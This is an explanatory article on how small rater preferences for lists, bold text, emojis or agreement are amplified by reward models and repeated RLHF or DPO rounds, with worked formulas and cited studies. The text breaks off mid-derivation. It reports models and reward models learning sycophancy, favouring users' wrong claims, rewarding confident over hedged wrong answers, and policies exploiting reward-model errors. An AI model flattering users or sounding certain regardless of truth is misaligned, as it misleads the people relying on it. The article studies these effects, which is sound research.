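# How slight rater biases grow through repeated preference training

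## Preference training and its repeated rounds

Preference training is the stage of building a chat model in which raters compare answers and developers train the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. Developers commonly repeat the process, collecting new comparisons on the newest model and training again. Raters have tastes that have little to do with quality, such as a mild liking for longer answers or for agreement with the user. Over repeated rounds, the effect of such a taste can stay mild or grow until nearly every answer shows it, depending on the details of the process.

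A bullet list is an example of a trait, a feature that an answer either has or lacks. Advice on sleeping better can be one plain sentence or half a page of headings, numbered steps and bullets. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) compares two such answers, a plain one from an early language model and a formatted one like those current models write, and argues that preference training largely changes this kind of style.

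### One round of training

Before raters compare any answers, developers take a language model that has learned to continue text and train it to respond to questions by imitating example answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and think of it as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. If the policy answers the sleep question with a list three times in ten, its probability of a list is 0.3.

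The developers then draw two answers from the policy for each of many prompts, and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a hired annotator, a user or another model. Often both answers contain a list, or neither does. Only a mixed pair, in which exactly one answer contains a list, gives direct evidence of whether the rater favors lists.

No group of raters can judge every answer that the training will produce, so developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with a new output layer that gives each answer a single score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the standard link between scores and choices, the Bradley-Terry model:

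P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Here R is the reward. The difference between the two rewards equals the log-odds of A winning, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that A wins. If the rewards are equal, A has an even chance of winning. Suppose raters choose the list in 55 percent of mixed pairs whose answers are otherwise equally good. The list's win probability, w, is then 0.55, and a reward model that fits those choices exactly gives the list a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A bonus of 2 would correspond to a win probability of 88 percent.

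In the last step the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. With no restraint, the algorithm would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to score highest, mistakes included. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is often the SFT model:

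training signal = R(answer) − β ln(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

Here π is the probability of the answer under the current policy, and π_ref is its probability under the reference policy. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The weight β is the KL coefficient. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy, so a bonus of 0.2 has more effect.

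Some developers skip parts of this process. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen answer against that of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. Lambert describes it as a simpler way to solve the same optimisation problem. Best-of-n uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. The developer draws n answers, keeps the one with the highest reward, and can then fine-tune the policy on the winners. Meta's reports use the term "rejection sampling" for the version with fine-tuning.

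### Random error and consistent bias

Raters misread, tire and click the wrong button. If those mistakes favour lists as often as plain prose, they cancel out as comparisons accumulate. A rater bias is a consistent preference for a trait when quality is equal, so it does not cancel out, and collecting more data only measures it more precisely. With 100 pairs that each compare a list with plain prose, a result of 55 to 45 is well within chance, because the standard error is five percentage points. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error falls to half a point, and the same split is clearly not due to chance. The split can occur even if most raters are unbiased. If one rater in ten always picks the list and the other nine have no preference, lists will still win about 55% of the time.

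In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested how much disagreement between annotators matters. Three annotators judged each pair in a sample of user conversations. One reward model was trained only on unanimous judgments, and another on a single judgment picked at random for each pair. The noise in the random judgments did almost no harm. On test pairs where all three annotators had agreed, the first model was right 70.86 percent of the time and the second 70.96 percent, compared with 66.84 percent for a baseline without this training.

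A taste that the annotators share would survive either treatment, and requiring them to agree can strengthen it. Suppose three raters judge independently, and each picks the list 55 percent of the time when a list and a plain answer are equally good. All three will pick the list in 16.6 percent of such pairs and the plain answer in 9.1 percent. If only the unanimous verdicts are kept, almost 65 percent of them will favour the list.

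A preference for lists is a bias only when the list adds nothing. A recipe is easier to follow in steps, so a model that learns to write recipes that way has improved. When lists add nothing, a policy that used them as often as raters choose them would do so in 55 percent of its answers. The bias has grown if the policy uses lists in a much higher share of those answers, say 80 or 99 percent, while the probability that raters choose the list is still 0.55.

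### Why developers repeat the process

A reward model is reliable mainly on answers similar to those it was trained on, and optimisation moves the policy's answers away from these. This leads to overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the human preference it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic split their preference comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They optimised a policy against the first model and scored it with the second. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the policy higher than the second did. Meta's developers warned in *Llama 2* (2023) that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly unless it is trained on answers from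 the latest policy.

Nie and colleagues' reward model quickly became less accurate on new data. The September 2024 version predicted the annotators' choice in 72.5 percent of pairs from its own newest batch, but in 57.2 percent of pairs from the October batch. On live conversations between annotators and the chatbot, its accuracy fell from 60.8 to 50.3 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Retraining with the October data raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1 percent for all pairs and 64.4 percent for live conversations.

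The remedy is to train in rounds, each time collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers, refitting the reward model and optimising the policy again. To check that the benefit did not come merely from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers, and another on the same number drawn evenly from early models, best-of-n selections and later rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy's answers.

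Shorter rounds seem to help further. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a Google model after every batch of 64 prompts. Their full method, which also selects informative comparisons, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the result of a single pass with 200,000. However, a larger reward model made the choices in place of human raters.

New comparisons correct the reward model's errors. If it overrates some odd phrase that raters dislike, the policy will start using the phrase, raters will reject it, and the next reward model will score it lower. New comparisons don't correct the raters' own liking for lists, because raters still choose the new lists 55 times in 100.

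### What one round hands to the next

That renewed preference may add to the old effect or merely replace it, depending on what carries over between rounds, and developers differ a good deal in what they keep. The most obvious thing to keep is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a first round raises the share of lists from 30 to 35 percent, a second round that continues from the same weights starts at 35 percent. If the developers go back to the SFT model, the second round starts at 30 percent, provided they have not changed the SFT examples. Bai and colleagues trained a new model in every round. Asghari and colleagues compared a periodic method, which restarts both models from their initial weights, with an online method, which keeps adjusting the same weights. Wolf and colleagues caution that continuing from the last policy is risky if later training cannot undo what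 that policy has learned.

The reference policy can also be fixed or moving. In *Llama 2*, the KL penalty grows with distance from the original policy. Nie and colleagues instead measure distance from a running average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints, and Asghari and colleagues from a running average of recent weights. Because such an average follows the policy, a slow drift towards lists incurs a much smaller penalty than it would against a fixed reference.

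Comparisons from earlier rounds are usually reused. The procedure in *RLHF Workflow* (2024) adds each round's data to everything collected before. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's developers trained the reward model on all the comparisons to date but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. Accumulating comparisons does not necessarily enlarge a bias by itself. If raters favor one kind of response 55:45, another 10,000 comparisons at the same ratio still put its win probability at 0.55.

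Training examples written by earlier models are easier to overlook. The Llama 3 team used models to produce most of its SFT data. For each prompt from its annotators, it typically sampled 10 to 30 answers from the latest chat model, usually the best one from the previous round, and kept the answer with the highest reward. A developer can therefore discard the old weights and still train the new model to imitate the old one's answers, including their use of lists.

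The Llama 2 team had a related problem. When it trained its third version only on samples from the second, the model got worse at composing rhymes. For later versions, the team mixed in the best samples from all earlier ones.

Prompts also carry style, because a chat prompt includes the conversation's earlier turns, half of which an earlier model wrote. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to imitation of previous turns, but the experiment does not rule out that rewards for a chatty tone that tends to come with emojis also contributed. Developers still have good reason to use recent conversations, because in a live test, prompts from the latest model's traffic raised a measure of engagement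 depth by 10.6 percent over prompts from older versions.

Finally, the raters may change. People who read lists all day may come to expect them, and annotators may receive new instructions. If a model does the rating, it may be related to the model being trained. The Llama 3 team had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade the correctness and style of code before that code entered the training data.

### Developers' reported practice

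In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained new reward models and policies roughly every week, with crowdworkers as raters. They worried that RLHF narrows the range of a model's answers, so they gave the crowdworkers several snapshots from different rounds at once. Meta later used a similar process on a larger scale for Llama 2. Its annotators supplied over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and the developers trained five successive RLHF versions, the earlier ones with rejection sampling alone and the last with reinforcement learning as well. For Llama 3, they ran six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO, with β at 0.1. In the early rounds, they found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in their data. They wrote rules to filter or rebalance such examples, so Llama 3 does not show what six rounds do without intervention.

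Nie and colleagues describe the longest documented series, 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025 for chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Every cycle began again from the Llama 3.1 weights. Trained annotators provided the main reward. The developers found signals from users, such as a thumbs-up, too easy to exploit, so they used them only to help rank candidate training answers. They also screened comparisons for large differences in length or emoji count, and tracked a dozen traits from version to version.

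The share of answers containing a list stayed fairly steady under this regime, with a relative change of 13.7 percent. The share with emojis jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team reduced it by changing the annotators' guidelines and the data. This correction depended on people watching a chart, though Nie and colleagues present the episode as evidence that the process corrects itself. By their own figures, emoji use still ended 238.5 percent above where it began. They did not measure the annotators' win probability for emojis, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from rater bias.

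The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as "an ongoing post-training process rather than a one-time algorithm", and notes that feedback from AI raters scales well but may inherit the judge model's biases. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), which describes multilingual training in several rounds, shows how small the role of human raters can become. In the second round, the reward comes from a judge model trained on 262,834 judging examples. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders to offset any bias toward the first, and the shortest answer earns a bonus if it is good enough. In the third round, the model learns from another model's outputs (distillation), without a reward model or a frozen reference policy.

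The training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses no new human labels. It takes its prompts from the data set released by Bai and colleagues but does not train on the human verdicts in it. Instead, it scores every answer with a publicly available reward model, minus a penalty for length. Raters' tastes therefore reach the policy indirectly, through the reward model. If that model gives answers a bonus for using lists, every developer who trains against it starts with the same bonus.

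## Small biases in ratings and how reward models learn them

The size of such a bonus depends on the raters' tastes, because the reward model learned from their choices. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users send a prompt to two chat models and vote for the better answer. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Bold text, lists and exclamation marks were also more common in the preferred answers.

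### Raw differences and matched pairs

The extra 32 words do not prove that voters like length. The two answers in an Arena vote usually come from different models, and the stronger model may write more because it covers more of the question. Voters who cared only about content would then usually choose the longer answer. Raw differences in length can also hide a preference for length. If weak models padded their answers, that preference could offset voters' preference for substance, and winning and losing answers might have the same average length.

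Matched pairs avoid this problem. A researcher takes one answer, changes only the trait, for instance by removing the bold type, and asks the rater to choose between the two versions. The share of choices favoring the version with the trait is a direct estimate of the win probability, w, which is one half for an unbiased rater.

Jargon and vagueness are harder to isolate than bold type. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied these and other traits in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add a trait, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any other changes the model tends to make would appear in both.

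Even a good matched pair may overstate how much a trait matters in practice. A list is more noticeable when it is the only difference between two answers than when the answers also differ in content, as they do in ordinary comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this as one reason why people favoured lists more strongly in the matched pairs than raters had in ordinary training data.

### Measured tastes of human raters

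Researchers who have only ordinary pairs can adjust statistically for other differences between the answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 comparisons from the crowdworker data of Bai and colleagues on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from all the features at once, which separates each feature's effect from the others as far as the labels allow.

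No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so the strongest preference was roughly 56:44. A 55:45 bias is therefore realistic for human ratings, at least in this data set. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

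More recent work seems to weaken the case against human raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often the right response. They used a grader model to judge how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the crowdworker data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a split of 59 to 41 without ties. The split is the same in Chatbot Arena and about 52 to 48 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

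These are raw pairs, so the splits reflect both raters' taste for agreement and the quality of the answers. The breakdown by type of claim suggests that quality accounts for a good part. When crowdworkers judged answers to a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by a margin of 14.5 percentage points. When the claim was an invalid one about morals or personal relations, the margin was 3.4 points. Arena voters showed the opposite pattern, with margins of 14.2 points for the valid claims and 23.4 points for the invalid ones. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won on the invalid claims.

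Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer a conjecture that might explain some of this variation. Raters may choose the answer that agrees with the user because it feels supportive, but they may also share the user's mistake and think the answer is correct. Shared mistakes should have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as Arena voters do. The data fit this only loosely, since crowdworkers, whom Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe as playing the user, leaned towards agreement slightly more than Arena voters overall.

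The best source here on how human raters judge matched pairs is Bharadwaj and colleagues, who collected three judgments on each of 100 pairs per trait and took the majority. People chose the flattering version about half the time, which shows no bias, but they chose the list version in the great majority of pairs. Majority voting exaggerates preferences a little, but with three raters it would only turn 55 percent into 57.5 percent, far too little to explain the result for lists. Developers therefore can't tell which preferences are slight without measuring them.

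### Measured biases of reward models

Zhang and colleagues used matched pairs to test models that developers use as raters. For each trait, they collected 200 answers that had it and made a second version of each without it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the version with the trait, counting a tie as half a win. GPT-4 Turbo acted as a judge, and the other three are open models trained to compare or score answers.

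| Model | Bold text | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 |

All four reward models favoured bold text, but their other biases mostly differed. FsfairX scored the version with emojis lower in 85 percent of pairs. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of content separately, was neutral on lists, at 50.5 percent, but still had the strongest bias towards bold. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so ArmoRM's 55 percent for emojis is compatible with no bias.

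These percentages are easy to misread because a reward model's win rate doesn't measure the same thing as a human rater's. A person who prefers bold text 55:45 picks the plain version 45 times in 100. A reward model that has learned exactly this preference adds 0.2 to the score of every bold answer, so if nothing else differs, the bold version wins 100 percent of the time. A win rate of 98 percent means that the bias is very consistent, but the bonus could be tiny or huge.

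One way to get some idea of a bias's size is to test whether the favored trait can lift a wrong answer above a right one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models this way, including the one that led RewardBench 2, a standard ranking of reward models. The length test used school mathematics problems and compared an incorrect solution of ordinary length with a correct one, first at about 170 words and then after a model had lengthened it to nearly 480. The oldest reward model barely distinguished the two at ordinary length, but often scored the correct solution higher once it was long. Several newer models became more likely to score the incorrect solution higher when the correct one was lengthened. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

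Fein and colleagues found a bias against hedging in all five reward models they tested. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers, and every model usually scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When they hedged the correct answers instead, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. Training on such scores would tend to reward a policy for sounding certain whether or not it was right.

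Bias towards agreeing with the user was harder to test fairly, because favouring the user's answer may be reasonable when a model cannot identify the correct one. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases, and the leaderboard's top model did so in 31 percent. The researchers also found smaller biases towards particular answer positions and the writing styles of particular language models.

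### From win probability to reward gap

The link between a rater's taste and the reward model's bonus follows from how developers fit the model. Suppose the training data contain n mixed pairs whose answers are otherwise equally good, and the answer with the trait wins k of them. Let b be the bonus for the trait. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-likelihood of these choices is

k ln σ(b) + (n − k) ln(1 − σ(b)), where σ(b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b))

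Training searches for the b that makes this as large as possible. The slope with respect to b is k − nσ(b), which is zero when σ(b) equals k/n, the observed win probability. Solving for b gives

b = ln(w / (1 − w))

When w = 0.55, the reward gap is 0.20, regardless of the number of pairs. Near an even split, each extra percentage point of w adds about 0.04 to the gap. Each point adds far more near the extremes. Raising w from 95 to 99 percent adds 1.65, which is more than raising it from 50 to 80 percent adds.

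| Win probability w | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |

The extra reward for a list is on the same scale as quality, so it can make up for lower quality. If the better of two plain answers wins 54 percent of the time, it leads by 0.16 in reward. If turning the worse answer into a list adds 0.20 to its reward, that answer will now win 51 percent of the time. A slight bias can reverse close comparisons like this one, but it hardly affects a comparison between a good answer and a bad one.

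Zhang and colleagues give examples of such reversals with GPT-4 as the judge. On a question about the length of a building's shadow, GPT-4 ranked a more rigorous solution above a simpler one. When the researchers put parts of the simpler solution in bold, GPT-4 ranked that solution first.

### Mixed pairs and rare strong losses

The calculation used only mixed pairs, and Shapira and colleagues explain why the others contribute nothing. If both answers contain a list, both receive the bonus, and it cancels out when the model subtracts one reward from the other. If neither contains a list, neither receives the bonus. The reward model can learn from such pairs what makes one list better than another, but not whether lists are better than prose. If the policy uses lists in 30 percent of its answers, 42 percent of randomly drawn pairs will be mixed. If it uses them in 95 percent, fewer than 10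 percent of pairs will be mixed.

Real answers differ in quality as well, so the win probability varies from one mixed pair to the next. To summarise a rater bias across all of them, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic. Their trait is agreement with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, let P be the probability that a particular agreeing answer beats a particular correcting answer. Then

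B = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If a single score per answer can reproduce all the raters' choices, each of these log-odds is the difference between two rewards. Their average is therefore the mean reward of agreeing answers minus the mean reward of correcting ones. The reward model favours agreement on average exactly when B is positive.

B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correcting answer with probability 0.61. The tenth endorses something dangerous, such as doubling the dose of a medicine, and wins with probability 0.01. Agreeing answers then win 55 percent of mixed pairs. The log-odds of the two probabilities are +0.45 and −4.60, so the average is 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.06. The reward model therefore scores agreement slightly lower on average, despite the same 55:45 ratio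 as before.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any overall win rate below 100 percent. The bonus of 0.20 is therefore correct only if the taste is about equally strong in every mixed pair. Conversely, a few overwhelming wins can produce a large positive gap even if the trait loses most of its contests.

A further complication is that one score per answer may be unable to reproduce the choices. Raters might prefer the first answer to the second for its tone, the second to the third for its accuracy, and the third to the first for its brevity, and no set of scores can match that. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also prove a safeguard. The gap is certain to be positive if

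B > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the fitted win probabilities for mixed pairs, and all these probabilities, true and fitted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. For a B of 0.20 and probabilities between 10 and 90 percent, the average error must be below about 1.8 percentage points. That is a demanding standard, so for slight biases the theory gives the likely direction of the learned taste rather than a guarantee.

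### Reward tilted towards the user's mistake

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often actual reward models favour agreement with a mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to correct it. Three public reward models scored all the answers.

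On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The rate was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when they only made a suggestion. The reward models favoured correction on the remaining prompts, so an average over all prompts could show no problem even though the models favoured agreement on about a third of them.

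There are two reasons to treat the figure as rough. The reward models are small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters) and may have lacked the relevant facts. The instructions to agree or correct also changed the tone of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone, so some of the tilt may be a preference for encouragement or confidence. Fein and colleagues ruled out missing knowledge in their test by using only questions that the reward model could answer, and they still found agreement with wrong suggestions at comparable or higher rates in four of the five models.

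### How a reward model becomes more biased than its data

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favor a trait. They began with 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public data set scored by GPT-4, and deleted the samples that contained the trait. Then they added a small number of matched pairs in which the version with the trait always won. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on this mixture and measured how often each model scored the version with the trait higher in separate matched pairs.

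| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Adding 0.7 percent, at most about 500 pairs, raised the win rate for lists from 51 to 77.5 percent and for bold text from 57.5 to 88 percent. For lists, most of the change came with about the first 100 pairs.

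All the evidence about the trait came from the 1 percent of the data that the researchers added. They had deleted every other sample with the trait, so the added pairs were apparently the only ones in which one response had it and the other did not. The response with the trait won every time, so the raters were in effect unanimous on lists versus prose. With w equal to 1, the formula for the reward gap has no upper limit, and the bonus stayed finite only because training was short. The experiment shows how few examples a reward model needs to learn a bias. It does not test whether a reward model exaggerates a 55:45 split, which would require adding pairs that favour the trait and pairs that oppose it in that ratio.

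The result suggests one way a reward model can end up more biased than its raters. Random rating errors average out for common traits such as lists, but rare traits appear in too few mixed pairs for this to happen reliably. If raters have no view on an unusual word and it occurs in only ten mixed pairs, there is an 11 percent chance of a split of 8:2 or more in either direction. A reward model that fits an 8:2 split in favour of the word gives it a bonus of 1.39, seven times the bonus for a 55:45 preference. Language has many rare traits, so chance is bound to favour a few of them, and the reward model can then develop a consistent bias towards them.

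The language model from which a reward model is trained may also contribute to the bias. Zhang and colleagues' first reward model was trained on comparisons without bold text, yet it favoured bold text in 57.5 percent of pairs. That is only about two standard errors above an even split, but it is the result we would expect if the language model already associated bold text with good answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues provide the best evidence here that real reward models exaggerate rater biases. They examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time, close to the 55:45 split in the running example. When only one contained a list, they had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. The researchers then used their matched pairs to test four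 reward models trained on the full collection, and compared the models' choices with people's.

For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs. Models that had only copied a slight human preference for these traits would be unlikely to differ so often. If people had favoured the jargon in at least half of the pairs, even a model that always scored it higher would have differed from them in at most half. So people mostly rejected the jargon or called a tie, while the reward models mostly scored it higher. Across the five traits in the study, the average correlation between having more of a trait and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models.

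The reward models did not exaggerate every bias. Their preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery was slightly weaker. But when chatbots acted as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for people. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge may introduce a bias that the human raters did not have.

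### Traits that accompany quality

A reward model can give a trait a bonus even when no rater likes it. Suppose raters care only about quality and choose the better answer 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that careful answers tend to contain lists, so the answer with a list is better in 60 percent of mixed pairs. Lists will then win 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54 percent, of mixed pairs. A reward model that detected quality perfectly would give lists no bonus, but one that could not detect quality at all would give them a bonus of 0.16, nearly as much as if raters really preferred lists 55:45. Actual reward models fall somewhere in between, and lists are much easier to detect than careful thought.

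Reward models may have learned to favor jargon in this way, if experts' answers in the training data contained more technical terms. Agreement is another likely case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that when a data set is full of valid claims, agreement can be rewarded for good reasons, yet a reward model can still learn to associate agreement in general with reward. Fein and colleagues found signs of such an association inside reward models. When they tried to remove the part of a model's internal representation that tracked agreement with the user, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without weakening agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

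According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models typically rely on several such traits at once, which are correlated with one another and each carry some information about quality. Length is the most familiar, and it can be rewarded even without a model of human preferences. The paper cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a checklist supplied the reward. Items that required something to be present made up 90.2 percent of the checklist's weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them. Answers grew longer during training, and this didn't depend on any item mentioning length.

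## What one round of optimisation does to a small bias

A reward model that has learned a 55:45 preference for lists gives every list a bonus of about 0.2. How far the policy then moves towards lists depends mainly on the KL coefficient β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. A simple formula for an idealised case implies that, with values of β that developers use, a single round can turn an occasional habit into a common one.

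### The optimum under a KL penalty

Consider one prompt. The policy gives each possible answer y a probability π(y), and training looks for the probabilities that maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimising under a constraint, which here is that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. The marginal gain is therefore equal for all answers:

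R(y) − β (ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) = a constant

Solving for ln π(y) gives

ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + R(y)/β + c

where c is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials turns this into

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training to the optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes β as setting how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the original model.

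Now suppose that a share p of the reference policy's answers contain a list, and that each list earns b more than a plain answer. After training, the total probability of lists is proportional to p exp(b/β) and that of plain answers to 1 − p. The new share p′ therefore satisfies

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × exp(b/β)

Training adds b/β to the policy's initial log-odds of writing a list. Since b is ln(w/(1 − w)), this multiplies the policy's odds by (w/(1 − w)) raised to the power 1/β. When β is 0.1, the multiplier is the tenth power of the raters' odds.

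### The worked example

For w = 0.55, the raters' odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22, and the tenth power of 1.22 is about 7.4. A policy that used lists in 10 percent of its answers before optimisation had odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 7.4 gives 0.83, or a share of 45 percent, so the raters' barely noticeable preference for lists has made the policy use them more than four times as often.

The table repeats the calculation for a weaker preference and for other values of β, always starting from 10 percent.

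| β | Share of lists if w = 0.51 | Share of lists if w = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 86% |
| 0.02 | 45% | over 99.9% |

A 51:49 preference has a bonus only a fifth as large as a 55:45 preference, so β must be five times smaller to produce the same effect. In the row for β = 1, a policy that started with lists in half of its answers would end with them in 55 percent, exactly as often as raters choose them. A β below 1 exaggerates the raters' preference, because training maximises the policy's reward and does not try to match the raters' proportions.

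DPO gives the same numbers. It fits β times the policy's change in log-odds directly to the raters' choices, so a 55:45 split implies a change of 0.2/β. The Llama 3 team used DPO with β = 0.1, the same value as in the main example.

### How far the example can be trusted

The calculation assumes that answers differ in reward only because some use a list. The result also holds if answers vary in quality by any amount, provided that quality varies in the same way among lists and plain answers, because the weights for quality then cancel. If lists tend to have better content than plain answers, the weights don't cancel, and the policy moves towards lists because of both the raters' bias and the better content.

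The rewards must also be on the Bradley-Terry scale. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still lead to different policies. If a model's scores are twice as large as they should be, training with β at 0.1 takes lists to 86 percent instead of 45. This makes published values of β hard to compare. The same paper reports training with β at 0.02, but we can't say that its policy would follow the last row of the table without knowing the scale of the rewards.

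Finally, training has to reach the optimum. Shapira and colleagues note that common reinforcement learning algorithms approximate it when they run nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. A developer who stops sooner will usually get a smaller shift. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran most of their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty against the initial policy. Without that penalty, the formula would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, so in such runs only the length of training limits the shift.

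A model that can't represent the optimal policy may instead settle on a narrower one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies tasks where each answer is either valid or invalid. The optimal policy would spread its probability over all the valid answers in the reference policy's proportions, but a language model may find it much easier to put nearly all of it on one. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is small, the gain in validity outweighs the penalty for losing variety, and training moves towards that narrow policy. This prediction is qualitative and concerns correctness rather than style. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weak penalty tends to narrow the policy even under perfect optimisation, because the penalty's strength helps define the distribution that training aims at.

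The theory predicts 45 percent under clean conditions, so the figure isn't a forecast for any particular chatbot. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same formula to shifts in the raters' own state and concludes that the size of the effect in actual RLHF systems "remains to be measured".

### The covariance result

In real training the reward depends on many things besides lists. Shapira and colleagues prove a result that covers this general case. (They use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so the formulas here convert it.) Let g(y) measure any behaviour, for example 1 if the answer contains a list and 0 if it doesn't. At the optimum,

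change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(R/β)) / Z

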